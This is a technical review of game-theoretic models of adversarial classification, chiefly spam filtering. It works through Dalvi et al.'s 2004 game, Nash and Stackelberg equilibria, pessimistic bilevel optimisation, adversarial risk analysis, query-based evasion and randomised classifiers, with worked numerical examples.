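*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the 2004 model as the first two steps of best-response dynamics, in which players take turns choosing the best response to each other's strategies. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated further rounds with a simplified adversary, but derived optimal strategies only for one move by each side.

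One reason is the number of possible strategies. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a classifier can block or deliver each of them, so the number of possible classifiers is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is doubly exponential in *n*. Two features allow 4 messages and 16 classifiers. Ten features allow 1,024 messages, and the number of classifiers has 309 digits. The best general algorithms that Dalvi and colleagues knew of for finding a Nash equilibrium could take time exponential in the number of strategies, which would make the search triply exponential in *n*. Faster algorithms exist for correlated equilibria, a looser concept in which the players can coordinate through a shared random signal, but they would still take doubly exponential time.

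Later researchers used the structure of the payoffs to find equilibria in related games. Examples include *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) and *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021).

The other reason is that an equilibrium strategy assumes opponents play optimally, and real ones do not. Such a strategy would limit the learner's losses against any opponent in a zero-sum game, but this game is not zero-sum. Dalvi and colleagues point out that standard game theory then gives no guidance on how to play against someone who makes mistakes. This objection is fair, but it also applies to their own solution, because the learner's reply assumes that the adversary always finds the lowest-cost disguise.

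The 2004 paper states a theorem for the special case in which, for every pair of messages, the adversary either can change the first into the second at a cost of 1 or cannot do so at all. In this case, the game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The paper omits the proof for lack of space.

The theorem is of limited use. The number of possible messages itself grows exponentially with the number of features, so 50 yes-or-no features already give more than 10¹⁵ messages. The calculation also requires the exact probability of every message, which neither player knows in practice. The existence of an equilibrium is unsurprising when the number of messages is finite, because Nash had proved by 1951 that every finite game has one if the players can randomise. Dalvi and colleagues left open the question of what form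 equilibria take in the general game.

All-or-nothing costs remain common in models of applicants. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), for example, uses a graph to specify which changes each person can make, and people make one of those changes if it gets them a favourable decision.

### The five assumptions

Dalvi and colleagues list five assumptions:

1. Both players know all the utilities and costs, as well as the naive Bayes model that the learner has trained.
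2. The adversary believes that the learner is unaware of it and is still using the original filter.
3. The learner believes that the adversary uses its optimal strategy against that filter.
4. The adversary has not tampered with the training data.
5. Every change has a positive cost, leaving a feature alone costs nothing, and changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through an intermediate value.

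The conditions on costs are the least troubling, because an adversary would take an indirect route whenever it cost less than a direct change. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) still treats similar conditions as natural. The assumption that the costs of separate changes add up is more restrictive. Replacing a word with a synonym involves removing one word and adding another, but it may do less harm to the message than either change alone. Li and Vorobeychik therefore propose a cost function that allows for such substitutions.

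Clean training data is a reasonable assumption for a new filter. The learner needs examples of what spammers would send if the filter did not exist, and spam collected before deployment can provide them, even if spammers wrote it to get past someone else's filter. But spam collected after deployment already includes disguises aimed at the learner's own filter.

The most important assumptions are complete information and the two about what each player believes. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the derivation uses complete information twice. The adversary needs the filter's details to find the cheapest disguise, and the learner needs the adversary's costs and utilities to predict that disguise. Dalvi and colleagues concede that the players are unlikely to know all this, but think each could make a rough guess. Rios Insua,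 Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, are more doubtful, because adversaries in security try to conceal information. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, reject the assumption that the adversary already knows the filter, and study attackers who have to learn about it.

A wrong estimate of what success is worth to the spammer can make the filter worse. Suppose the learner in the example believes success is worth 6 when it is actually worth 3. Disguising the original message costs 4, so the spammer sends all 180 copies unchanged. The original filter would have blocked them, but the new one delivers them because the learner expected every spammer to disguise that message.

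Naveiro and colleagues tested the effect of a similar mistake on 4,601 emails, with a simulated adversary who could add one word to each spam message. They compared a game-theoretic filter, designed as if the adversary's estimate of the chance of being caught were known exactly, with a filter that allowed for uncertainty about that estimate. The two performed similarly when the adversary behaved almost as expected. When the adversary's estimates differed more from the assumed values, the second filter did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87%.

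Other defences need less precise knowledge of the adversary's costs. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) write that researchers largely stopped considering manipulation costs after the discovery of attacks on image classifiers, and instead limited how far an altered input could be from the original. They return to costs for problems such as fraud detection, where it is unclear whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is "imperceptible" but the fraudster still has to pay for each change. Their learner needs only a lower bound on the adversary's costs, because a classifier that withstands every attack affordable at those costs also withstands an adversary who has to pay more. The 2004 reply lacks this safety margin because it stops blocking messages that it expects the adversary to disguise.

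Kireev and colleagues also drop the simplification that success is worth the same for every input, which is not one of the five assumptions. A fraudulent payment of $2,000 can be worth much more than one of $200, so a fraudster will spend more to disguise it. In their tests, defences that treated all inputs as equally valuable could make a classifier less robust against adversaries who valued some attacks more than others.

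## Computing an equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues worked out one move for each side. If the two sides kept taking turns until neither could do better by changing its strategy, the result would be a Nash equilibrium. But the turns can go on forever, even in a game that has an equilibrium.

### When taking turns never settles

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this for a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a number called a weight and adds the results to get a score. In the examples below, a spam filter blocks messages with positive scores and delivers the rest. The 2004 filter is also linear, because each feature adds its own amount to the log-odds.

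In the game that Balcan and colleagues study, the adversary can shift every feature of every input up or down by at most a fixed amount. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary maximises the learner's loss. Adversarial training, a standard way to harden image classifiers, alternates between the two players' moves in this game. The learner finds the most damaging changes to its training examples, refits the classifier to the changed examples, and repeats.

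Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in spam and −0.01 in genuine mail, and the adversary can shift it by at most 0.02 in either direction. The learner gives the feature a positive weight, because high values suggest spam. The adversary then shifts the feature down by 0.02 in spam and up by 0.02 in genuine mail, which makes the averages −0.01 and 0.01. High values now suggest genuine mail, so the learner refits with a negative weight. The adversary reverses its shifts, the averages become 0.03 and −0.03, and the learner goes back to a positive weight.

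Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a weak feature always becomes zero or changes sign in the next round. If there are enough weak features and the learner penalises large weights strongly enough, the classifier never settles.

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium. The adversary shifts the feature by only 0.01, so that it averages zero in both classes and no longer helps the learner tell them apart. The learner gives it a weight of zero, and the adversary has no reason to change its shift because the feature no longer affects the score. Every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which ignores all the features the adversary can shift far enough to make useless. The players don't reach this equilibrium by taking turns, because the adversary shifts a feature as far as it can whenever the feature's weight is not zero.

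In a simulation, Balcan and colleagues combined 2,000 weak features with one reliable feature that was right 70% of the time. When the learner and adversary took turns, the resulting classifier was right about every unaltered input and wrong about every attacked one. Balcan and colleagues then found the equilibrium directly by substituting a formula for the adversary's worst shift into the learner's training objective and minimising the result. This classifier was right 70% of the time, with or without an attack.

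The failure depends on how fully the learner responds in each round. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, taking turns did about as well as the direct method when the learner adjusted its weights by one small step per round. It did much worse when the learner took several steps and came closer to a best response. Taking turns reaches an equilibrium in many other kinds of game, so the result is a reason for caution about the procedure and does not show that it always fails.

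### The worst-case classifier

The direct solution is a minimax classifier, which minimizes the worst-case loss. The worst case is easy to calculate for a linear classifier when there is a limit on how far the adversary can change each feature. With weights of 3 and −1 and a limit of 0.02, the adversary can lower the score of any spam message by 0.02 × (3 + 1) = 0.08 and raise the score of any genuine message by the same amount. The learner therefore trains as if every score were shifted by 0.08 toward the wrong side of the threshold.

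A minimax learner's loss cannot exceed the worst case it planned for, whatever the adversary wants, as long as the adversary's changes stay within the assumed limits. But if the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the learner may give up too much for this guarantee. In the game with a light and a strict filter, the learner's worst payoff is −6 with the light filter and −7 with the strict one, so a minimax learner picks the light filter and gets −6. It would get −5 by committing to the strict filter, but it prepares for scams even though the spammer would then get a higher payoff from adverts.

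The assumption of opposed interests is especially odd for genuine mail. Brückner and Scheffer's models treat all senders, honest and dishonest, as a single adversary. In their worst-case version, this adversary gains whatever the learner loses on each message, so it alters genuine mail to get it blocked, whereas real senders of genuine mail want it delivered.

Other worst-case filters let the adversary change only spam. In one that Brückner and colleagues used for comparison, the adversary could delete up to 25 words from each spam message. It faced no penalty for deletions within that limit, and on each of four email collections it averaged between 23.9 and 24.8 deletions per message. A real spammer might delete far fewer words to keep the sales pitch intact. In tests on later email, Brückner and Scheffer's worst-case version performed worse more often than better when compared with their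 versions that assumed a less hostile adversary.

### The Nash model

Brückner and colleagues instead give each side its own costs and assume that both move at the same time. Let *w* be the list of weights, *x* the original features of a message, and *x*′ its features after the adversary has changed them. The score of the changed message is *w*·*x*′, the sum of each weight times its feature. If all messages matter equally, the two sides minimise these costs:

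- Learner: the average of *L*(*w*·*x*′, label), plus (λ/2)‖*w*‖².
- Adversary: the average of *A*(*w*·*x*′) + (ρ/2)‖*x*′ − *x*‖².

*L* is the learner's loss as a function of a message's score, and *A* is the adversary's. The learner penalises the sum of the squared weights, ‖*w*‖², because large weights tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, and λ sets the size of this penalty. The adversary's penalty for changing a message grows with the square of the distance between the original and the changed message, and ρ sets its size.

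In one version, called Nash logistic regression, the adversary's loss from a score *z* is ln(1 + *e*ᶻ), which is high for messages that the filter is likely to block. The learner has the same loss for genuine mail, because both sides do better when that mail gets through. For spam, the learner's loss is ln(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which falls as the score rises, so the two sides' interests conflict only over spam. At the equilibrium for one email provider's data, the modelled senders added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2, but made fewer than two changes to each genuine message.

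#### Conditions for a single equilibrium

At least one equilibrium exists if two sets of conditions hold. First, the losses are smooth and convex, meaning that they never curve downwards, and the penalties are smooth and curve upwards everywhere. Second, the possible weights and the possible messages each form a closed, bounded and convex set, so any mixture of two possible messages is also possible. Word lists violate convexity, because a message cannot contain half a word. Brückner and colleagues expect that allowing in-between messages makes the filter more defensive than it should be, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

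The equilibrium is unique under three further conditions:

1. The two losses have the same curvature at every score, as they do in Nash logistic regression.
2. The product of λ and ρ is large enough. For Nash logistic regression with equally important messages, λ must be at least 1/ρ.
3. If the two sides attach different importance to individual messages, the cost of changing one message does not depend on changes to the others.

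The second condition requires the learner to rely less on the details of its old data when the adversary can change messages more. If ρ is 8, λ must be at least 0.125. If the penalty for changes is 16 times smaller, so that ρ is 0.5, λ must be at least 2.

These conditions replace a faulty result in Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). The proof wrote a matrix as the sum of two matrices whose eigenvalues had positive real parts, and concluded that the sum must have the properties needed for a unique equilibrium. This does not follow in general. The matrices with rows (1, 5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (5, 1) each have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has the eigenvalues 7 and −3. Kanzow found the error and coauthored the corrected version.

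The paper gives two algorithms for finding the equilibrium. One calculates each side's best response but moves only part of the way towards it, choosing a step that reduces the total amount the players could gain by changing their strategies. That total is zero only at an equilibrium. Taking partial steps avoids the problem with full best responses, but the algorithm took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

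#### Why playing the equilibrium can go badly

Dalvi and colleagues object that real opponents do not play optimally, and that objection applies here too. The equilibrium strategy is the learner's best choice only if the adversary plays optimally, knows both sides' costs, and moves without seeing the filter. Brückner and Scheffer warn that both sides may do arbitrarily badly if the adversary deviates.

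Brückner and colleagues measured how the Nash filter performs when senders deviate from equilibrium by not adapting at all. They used the F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are spam. On the email provider's data, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 against unchanged mail and the Nash filter scored 0.924. When the senders played their equilibrium strategy, logistic regression scored 0.912 and the Nash filter scored 0.925. The Nash filter therefore scored 0.033 lower if the senders didn't adapt and 0.013 higher if they adapted as expected. On a collection from mailing lists, the trade-off was much better, with the Nash filter scoring 0.003 lower in the first case and 0.018 higher in the second.

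A game with several equilibria poses a different problem, because the two sides may choose strategies from different equilibria. Suppose a provider can tune its filter for plain or formatted mail. Both sides do well if the senders use the matching format. Otherwise, the filter blocks a lot of genuine mail and both do badly. Both matching pairs are therefore equilibria. But if the provider tunes its filter for plain mail while the senders expect a filter for formatted mail, the formats won't match, even though each side has chosen an equilibrium strategy.

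In practice, the condition on λ and ρ was stricter than necessary. Brückner and colleagues restarted their algorithms from different points and always reached the same equilibrium, even when the product of λ and ρ was only a quarter of the required value. When it was an eighth or less, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

The learner must also know ρ. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on old messages and checking the filter on somewhat newer ones. Changing ρ barely changed the results on the newer messages, but it had a much larger effect on the test messages, which came later still. They concluded that ρ is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the adversary's future mail or other knowledge of the adversary.

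### The Stackelberg model

In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the learner chooses *w* first and the adversary sees it before responding. Other researchers make the adversary the leader, which leaves the learner with an ordinary training problem. With the learner as leader, and the same costs as before, the problem is to

minimise over *w* the average of *L*(*w*·*x*′, label) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²,

where each *x*′ minimises *A*(*w*·*x*′) + (ρ/2)‖*x*′ − *x*‖².

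This is a bilevel optimisation problem, since one minimisation contains another. Each time the learner considers a different set of weights, it must recompute the adversary's response for every message. Such problems are NP-hard even if the objectives and constraints at both levels are linear.

#### From two levels to one

The quadratic manipulation cost makes the adversary's problem much simpler. We can split any change to a message into a part that points along the list of weights and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds to the manipulation cost but does not affect the score, so the adversary leaves it out. The changed message must therefore be

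*x*′ = *x* + τ*w*

for some number τ, which is negative if the adversary wants a lower score. This reduces the adversary's choice from thousands of features to one number per message. The new score is *w*·*x* + τ‖*w*‖², and the manipulation cost is (ρ/2)τ²‖*w*‖². The adversary's total cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero:

*A*′(*w*·*x* + τ‖*w*‖²)‖*w*‖² + ρτ‖*w*‖² = 0.

Dividing by ‖*w*‖² gives

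τ = −*A*′(*w*·*x* + τ‖*w*‖²)/ρ.

*A*′ is the slope of the adversary's loss, so the adversary moves a message further when lowering the score reduces that loss more and when the manipulation cost is lower. If *A* is smooth and convex, the equation has exactly one solution, because the manipulation cost always curves upwards.

The learner can now replace the inner minimisation with this equation. It chooses *w* and one value of τ for each training message to minimise its loss on the new scores, subject to the equation. This problem has only one level but is generally not convex, so standard software may find a solution that is only locally optimal.

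#### A worked example

The simplest adversary has a linear loss, *A*(*z*) = *z*, so each point off the score is worth the same. The slope *A*′ is 1, which makes τ equal to −1/ρ. Every score therefore falls by

‖*w*‖²/ρ,

the squared length of the weights divided by the adversary's cost parameter. If all messages count equally, genuine mail falls by the same amount as spam.

Suppose the squared length is 4, ρ is 16, and a spam message has a score of 0.20. The filter has no intercept (a constant that some classifiers add to every score), so halving all the weights halves the score.

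| | Original weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the weights | 4 | 1 |
| Score before the change | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fall in score | 4/16 = 0.25 | 1/16 = 0.0625 |
| Score after the change | −0.05 | 0.0375 |
| Verdict | Deliver | Block |

Halving the weights halves the original score but divides the adversary's reduction by four. Multiplying the weights by any factor between 0 and 0.8 would catch this message. Without an adversary, such scaling would not change any classification. The learner doesn't shrink the weights to zero, because its loss penalises scores that are too close to the threshold.

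This benefit depends on an adversary who cares about the score itself. The spammer in the 2004 model cares only about the verdict, so halving the weights would make no difference. The message's distance from the threshold is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 0.20/2 = 0.1 before halving and 0.10/1 = 0.1 afterwards. The cost of getting just past the filter is therefore (16/2) × 0.1² = 0.08 in both cases, and a spammer who values delivery at more than that would change the message either way. The linear loss is more plausible for senders who don't know exactly where the threshold is and want to lower their score as far as is worth the cost.

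Brückner and Scheffer show that the linear case is closely related to an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. An ordinary support vector machine is trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and genuine mail a score of at most −1. If the adversary will lower every score by 0.25, the learner should aim for at least 1.25 for spam and at most −0.75 for genuine mail, so spam needs a wider margin than genuine mail. As ρ grows, the difference disappears and the method becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

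With the loss ln(1 + *e*ᶻ), the adversary has little reason to alter a message that is already likely to get through. If the weights have a squared length of 4 and ρ is 16, the adversary lowers the score of a spam message at 3 by about 0.24, but lowers the score of a genuine message at −3 by only about 0.01. Brückner and Scheffer saw the same pattern on real email. When ρ was 4, the modelled senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per genuine message. When ρ was 1,024, they changed fewer than two words per spam message and none in genuine mail.

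#### What the model assumes

The Stackelberg model does not require a unique Nash equilibrium or an adversary who can predict the learner's choice. But it keeps two demanding assumptions of the 2004 game, that the adversary responds optimally and that the learner knows the adversary's costs.

Reducing the two levels to one also requires every point in the feature space to correspond to a possible message, which isn't true when each word is either present or absent. If τ*w* means removing 0.3 of "refinance", no real message matches the solution exactly. A quadratic cost is also higher for a large change to one feature than for small changes to several features that add up to the same amount, which may poorly describe how words affect a sales pitch.

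### When the adversary has several best responses

In a more general bilevel problem, the adversary may have several equally good responses that do different amounts of damage to the learner. In an optimistic model it picks the least damaging of these, and in a pessimistic model the most damaging. The pessimistic model is still less pessimistic than minimax, because the adversary puts its own payoff first and considers damage to the learner only to break ties.

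Brückner and Scheffer state their problem in pessimistic form, but their assumptions make the adversary's best response unique, so there are no ties to break. Without those assumptions the problem is much harder. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes a pessimistic problem as effectively a three-level task, because the solver must also find the most harmful of the adversary's best responses. Stein and Zemkoho (2026) write in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* that the pessimistic version has received less attention than the optimistic one.

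A pessimistic problem may have no solution. In the game with two filters, scams and adverts are equally profitable for the adversary if the learner runs the strict filter on half of all messages. An optimistic learner then expects adverts and a payoff of −3, while a pessimistic one expects scams and −6.5. The pessimistic learner has to run the strict filter on more than half of messages to make adverts more profitable than scams, but whatever share it picks, one closer to half would be better, so there is no best choice. The conditions that guarantee a solution rule out this kind of sudden change in the adversary's best responses.

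Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop the assumptions that the adversary's problem is convex and has a unique solution. They also work with the original words, whereas Brückner and Scheffer first transform messages into another feature space. Their adversary controls how often each word appears in newly generated spam instead of editing existing messages, and the learner trains on a mixture of this spam and real mail.

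To generate a message, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each word and includes the word if the number is above a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.9 puts the word in about 10% of messages. The adversary chooses the cutoffs. A smooth curve replaces the abrupt switch at each cutoff so that the solver can calculate how small changes in the cutoffs affect the costs.

Benfield and colleagues prove that this adversary can have several best responses, but the two responses in their proof produce the same message, so the adversary's choice between them makes no difference to the learner. The proof therefore does not show how often the pessimistic assumption matters.

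The solver looks for stationary points, where small changes bring no improvement to a first approximation. Such a point may not give the best classifier, or even the adversary's best response. With the 1,000 words used in the tests, the solver has to satisfy 5,000 equations with 3,001 unknowns. The results depended heavily on the starting point, and starting from word frequencies in a sample of real messages was the most reliable. Too much generated data also worsened the results, and the classifier usually did best when the generated messages amounted to 5% or 7.5% of the spam or fake reviews in the training data.

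### Keeping the modelled adversary realistic

The 2024 model does not penalize the adversary for its changes. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* that an unpenalized adversary can produce spam that is indistinguishable from genuine mail. A spam message changed this much no longer advertises anything.

Training on unrealistic spam can make the classifier less accurate. Suppose the training data contain 90 genuine order confirmations, and the modelled adversary adds 10 identical messages labelled as spam. The learner will treat order confirmations as more suspicious, although no real spammer would gain by sending them.

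An unrestricted adversary may also choose gibberish. Benfield and colleagues give the example of a spam message telling the reader to click a link to recover a compromised account. They used BERT, a Google language model, to turn the message into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier that caught it. A version reworded to warn that the account was in danger got past the classifier and gave the adversary a loss of 0.869. A string of random letters gave a loss of only 0.443, so the modelled adversary would prefer it, even though it could not persuade anyone to click.

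They address this by giving the adversary real messages to modify and limiting how far it can move them. They measure the change by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The reworded message had a similarity of 0.992 to the original and the random letters had 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 would allow the rewording and exclude the random letters. This limit does not fit Brückner and Scheffer's convex model, which is one reason to use the harder pessimistic method.

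The same problem arises when the learner predicts a number. In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) describe a homeowner who lies about the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. An unrestricted adversary would claim that a house 4 km from the station is right next to it, but a surveyor would easily spot this. A smaller exaggeration is more realistic and may still raise the valuation.

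The evidence that unrestricted adversaries harm classifiers is indirect, because Benfield and colleagues did not measure how often the generated spam became identical to genuine mail. They compared minimum similarities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on email, with 100 random starting points for each, and the loosest limit, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median performance. The restricted model's results also varied much less across starting points than those of the 2024 model, although its advantage in the best results was smaller.

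The right limit is hard to know in advance. A learner with both the original and altered versions of some spam messages could measure how far real spammers move them, but Benfield and colleagues note that such pairs are rarely available and suggest trying several limits instead. Their comparison with the unrestricted model used a minimum of 0.999, while their example of realistic rewording scored 0.992. A limit that tight may exclude some changes that real spammers would make, although the two figures come from BERT representations of different lengths and are not directly comparable.

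## Uncertain adversaries, probing and randomised classifiers

The equilibrium models assume that each side knows the other's costs, and the Stackelberg model also assumes that the adversary can see the filter. In practice, a spammer has to find out what the filter blocks, and the filter's owner can only guess what a delivered message is worth to the spammer.

### Learning a classifier from its answers

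Lowd and Meek assume that an adversary can query the filter by sending it any message and seeing whether it gets through, for instance by mailing a test account. The adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and knows how much each change to the ideal sales pitch would weaken it. The adversary then looks for the message that weakens the pitch least among those the filter will deliver. It doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter to do this, because a spammer would never send most of the messages that the filter can classify.

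Lowd and Meek call the problem learnable for a type of classifier if some procedure always solves it with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. They prove two results for linear classifiers:

- If features can take any numerical value and the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the adversary can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. Greater precision takes few extra queries.
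- If each word is either present or absent and every change costs the same, the adversary can find a message that costs at most twice the minimum.

The second result holds even though learning the filter is hard. Just deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. An adversary can therefore easily evade a filter that is too complicated to reconstruct.

Some classifiers resist this kind of probing. One example, though unusable for email, is a filter that delivers only two of all possible messages. An adversary who knows one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

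A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and another linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and simulated an adversary who could change only words from a fixed list. With 1,000 common English words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against the other filter. With 23,000 words, the medians were 261,000 and 119,000. The typical attack had a cost at most 17% above the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. The adversary never found a starting point in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the other filter. A strict limit on queries would hinder this adversary, although Lowd and Meek note that someone who knows the field could need far fewer.

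Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove more broadly that if a learner can efficiently learn a type of classifier from labelled data, an adversary can efficiently copy the trained classifier from its outputs. The adversary's task is in one way easier than the learner's, because at least one filter of that type fits the outputs perfectly, while there may be none that fits real mail perfectly. However, the theorem only guarantees agreement on the kind of inputs that the adversary observed, so a copy that matches the filter on 99% of ordinary mail may not match it on the unusual message that a spammer wants to send.

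### Adversarial risk analysis

The learner can't send queries to a spammer. Adversarial risk analysis instead treats the adversary's decision as an uncertain event and helps the learner choose the best verdict given that uncertainty. Naveiro and colleagues apply it to the 2004 game. As in that game, the learner works out how common a received message *x*′ is among spam once the adversary has acted, but it now weights each possible original *x* by a probability:

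*P*ₐ(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *q*(*x* → *x*′) *P*(*x* | spam).

Here *q*(*x* → *x*′) is the learner's probability that an adversary with spam message *x* would send it as *x*′. The learner then chooses the verdict with the highest expected utility. In the 2004 model, the learner knows what the adversary will do, so every *q* is 0 or 1.

Allowing for uncertainty about the spammer's payoff can prevent the error described earlier, in which the learner delivered 180 undisguised spam copies because it assumed success was worth 6 to the spammer when it was worth 3. Suppose it had instead assigned a 70% probability to 6 and 30% to 3. It would then have expected 0.3 × 180 = 54 undisguised spam copies for the one genuine copy, and blocked the undisguised message. It would still have blocked the fully disguised version, where the odds of spam were about 38 to 1. The only loss compared with the 2004 solution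 is that one more genuine message is blocked. With a blocking threshold of 9 to 1, the learner blocks the undisguised message whenever it assigns more than a 5% probability to the spammer sending it.

#### Simulating the adversary's decision

To estimate *q*, the learner chooses probability distributions for the adversary's gain from a delivered message, its loss from a blocked one, the cost of each change, its willingness to take risks, and its estimate of how likely each version is to be blocked. The learner then draws a value from each distribution, finds the attack that would maximise this simulated adversary's expected utility, and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 simulated adversaries leave a message unchanged, the learner sets *q* for that choice to 0.3.

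| Step | Equilibrium with common knowledge | Adversarial risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the adversary's gains and costs | Fixed numbers that both sides know | Distributions that the learner chooses |
| Describe the adversary's view of the filter | Correct at equilibrium | Another distribution, which allows for mistakes |
| Predict the attack | The adversary's equilibrium strategy | The share of simulated adversaries who choose each attack |
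| Choose the filter | A best response to a strategy that is itself a best response to the filter | The highest expected utility, given those shares |

The learner solves an ordinary decision problem, so it does not need an equilibrium to exist or be unique. But its solution may not be stable. A spammer who works out the new filter may change tactics, and the learner would then have to revise its distributions.

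#### Where the probabilities come from

The learner can estimate word frequencies from clean training data, but has to judge the adversary's utilities. Naveiro and colleagues model these with gamma distributions, partly because a best guess and a spread are enough to specify one. In their spam example, the adversary loses 5 on average when a message is blocked and gains 5 on average when one is delivered, each with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Adding a word costs between 0.4 and 0.6. These figures are assumptions, and the simulated spammers in the main test had exactly the average utilities and costs that the learner assumed.

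The adversary's beliefs are harder to specify. A spammer's expectations of the filter depend on what the spammer thinks the learner expects, and so on without end. An equilibrium avoids this regress by requiring both sides' expectations to be correct. In adversarial risk analysis, the learner follows this chain of expectations until it has no more information, then uses a distribution that favours no particular answer.

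In their example, Naveiro and colleagues stop at the first step. They take the learner's probability that a message is spam and assume that the spammer's estimate varies around it. The spammer is therefore right on average, which keeps part of the common-knowledge assumption. The learner also has to choose how much the estimate varies. In the spam tests, false positives and false negatives both became more common as the learner assumed more uncertainty.

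The same issue arises outside classification. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) uses adversarial risk analysis to route a convoy through a city during an insurgency. The traveller is unsure what type of opponent she faces, but in the model that opponent still knows the payoffs and costs perfectly.

The calculations can also be slow. With *n* words there are 2ⁿ possible manipulations, and the learner must run a separate simulation for each possible original of each message. Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by limiting how many words the spammer can add in the model, or by sampling the originals.

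Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, sample possible original inputs instead of listing them. They draw an input at random from a model of clean data, simulate what the adversary would do with it, and keep it only if the result matches the input the classifier received, or comes close to it when inputs are complex. The classifier then averages its class probabilities over the kept inputs. This works for many more types of classifier than the earlier method, which needed a model of how each class generates its inputs. For very large problems, they train the classifier on simulated attacks to avoid running the simulation for every new input.

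### Why the learner may need to randomise

Even a learner who knows all the payoffs may have no stable fixed rule. Dritsoula and colleagues discuss, for example, an app store that detects malicious apps after publication. Such an app may trick people into clicking on adverts, and its developer keeps the money already earned even if the store later bans the app.

In the following invented example, the developer can aim for a low, medium or high number of clicks. A ban costs the developer 5 in future income and benefits the store by the same amount. There are ten honest apps for every malicious one, and the store loses 1 for each honest app it bans.

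| Clicks | Developer's reward | Share of honest apps | Chance of a ban at equilibrium | Developer's choice at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 5 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| High | 7 | 10% | 100% | 60% |

If the store bans only apps with high clicks, the developer chooses medium. The store's best response is then to ban medium instead, because catching the malicious app gains it 5, while banning the two honest apps with medium clicks loses it only 2. The developer then moves to high, the store goes back to banning high, and the cycle repeats.

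The mixed strategies in the table end the cycle. With a 60% chance of a ban, medium gives the developer a payoff of 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. High gives 7 − 5 = 2 and low gives 1, so the developer does equally well with medium or high and worse with low. If the developer chooses medium 40% of the time, banning medium gains the store 0.4 × 5 = 2, which equals its loss of two honest apps, so the store has no reason to change either.

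#### The form of the equilibrium

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the learner needs only a random threshold on the attacker's reward. In the example, the store draws an amount at random and bans every app whose clicks would earn a malicious developer at least that much. With *m* possible attacks, this reduces the number of classifiers to consider from 2ᵐ to *m* + 1. Standard methods such as logistic regression instead fix the shape of the boundary regardless of what an attack is worth.

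Except at the ends of the range, the probability of each threshold is the increase in reward from the next lower threshold, divided by the attacker's loss if detected. The threshold at high has a probability of (7 − 5)/5 = 40%, and the threshold at medium has the remaining 60%. The attacker uses only the most rewarding attacks and, except at the ends of the range, chooses each in proportion to how common it is among honest users.

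Dalvi and colleagues' objection that real adversaries make mistakes applies less to this equilibrium. The game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, although it is not zero-sum itself. The learner's equilibrium strategy therefore also maximises its worst-case payoff, so an attacker who behaves unexpectedly cannot push the learner's average payoff below the equilibrium level. However, the learner must know the attacker's rewards and cost of detection to calculate the probabilities, and the model assumes that these rewards and costs are common knowledge. It also assumes that attackers keep their reward when caught, which doesn't fit a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them.

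Randomisation has mixed effects on honest developers. With randomisation, the store bans 22% of their apps at equilibrium. If it had to commit to a fixed rule that the developer could see, its best choice would be to ban all apps with medium or high click counts, which would remove 30% of honest apps. But the random rule can treat two honest apps with the same number of clicks differently, which is unfair to their developers.

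#### Adding randomness to the Nash model

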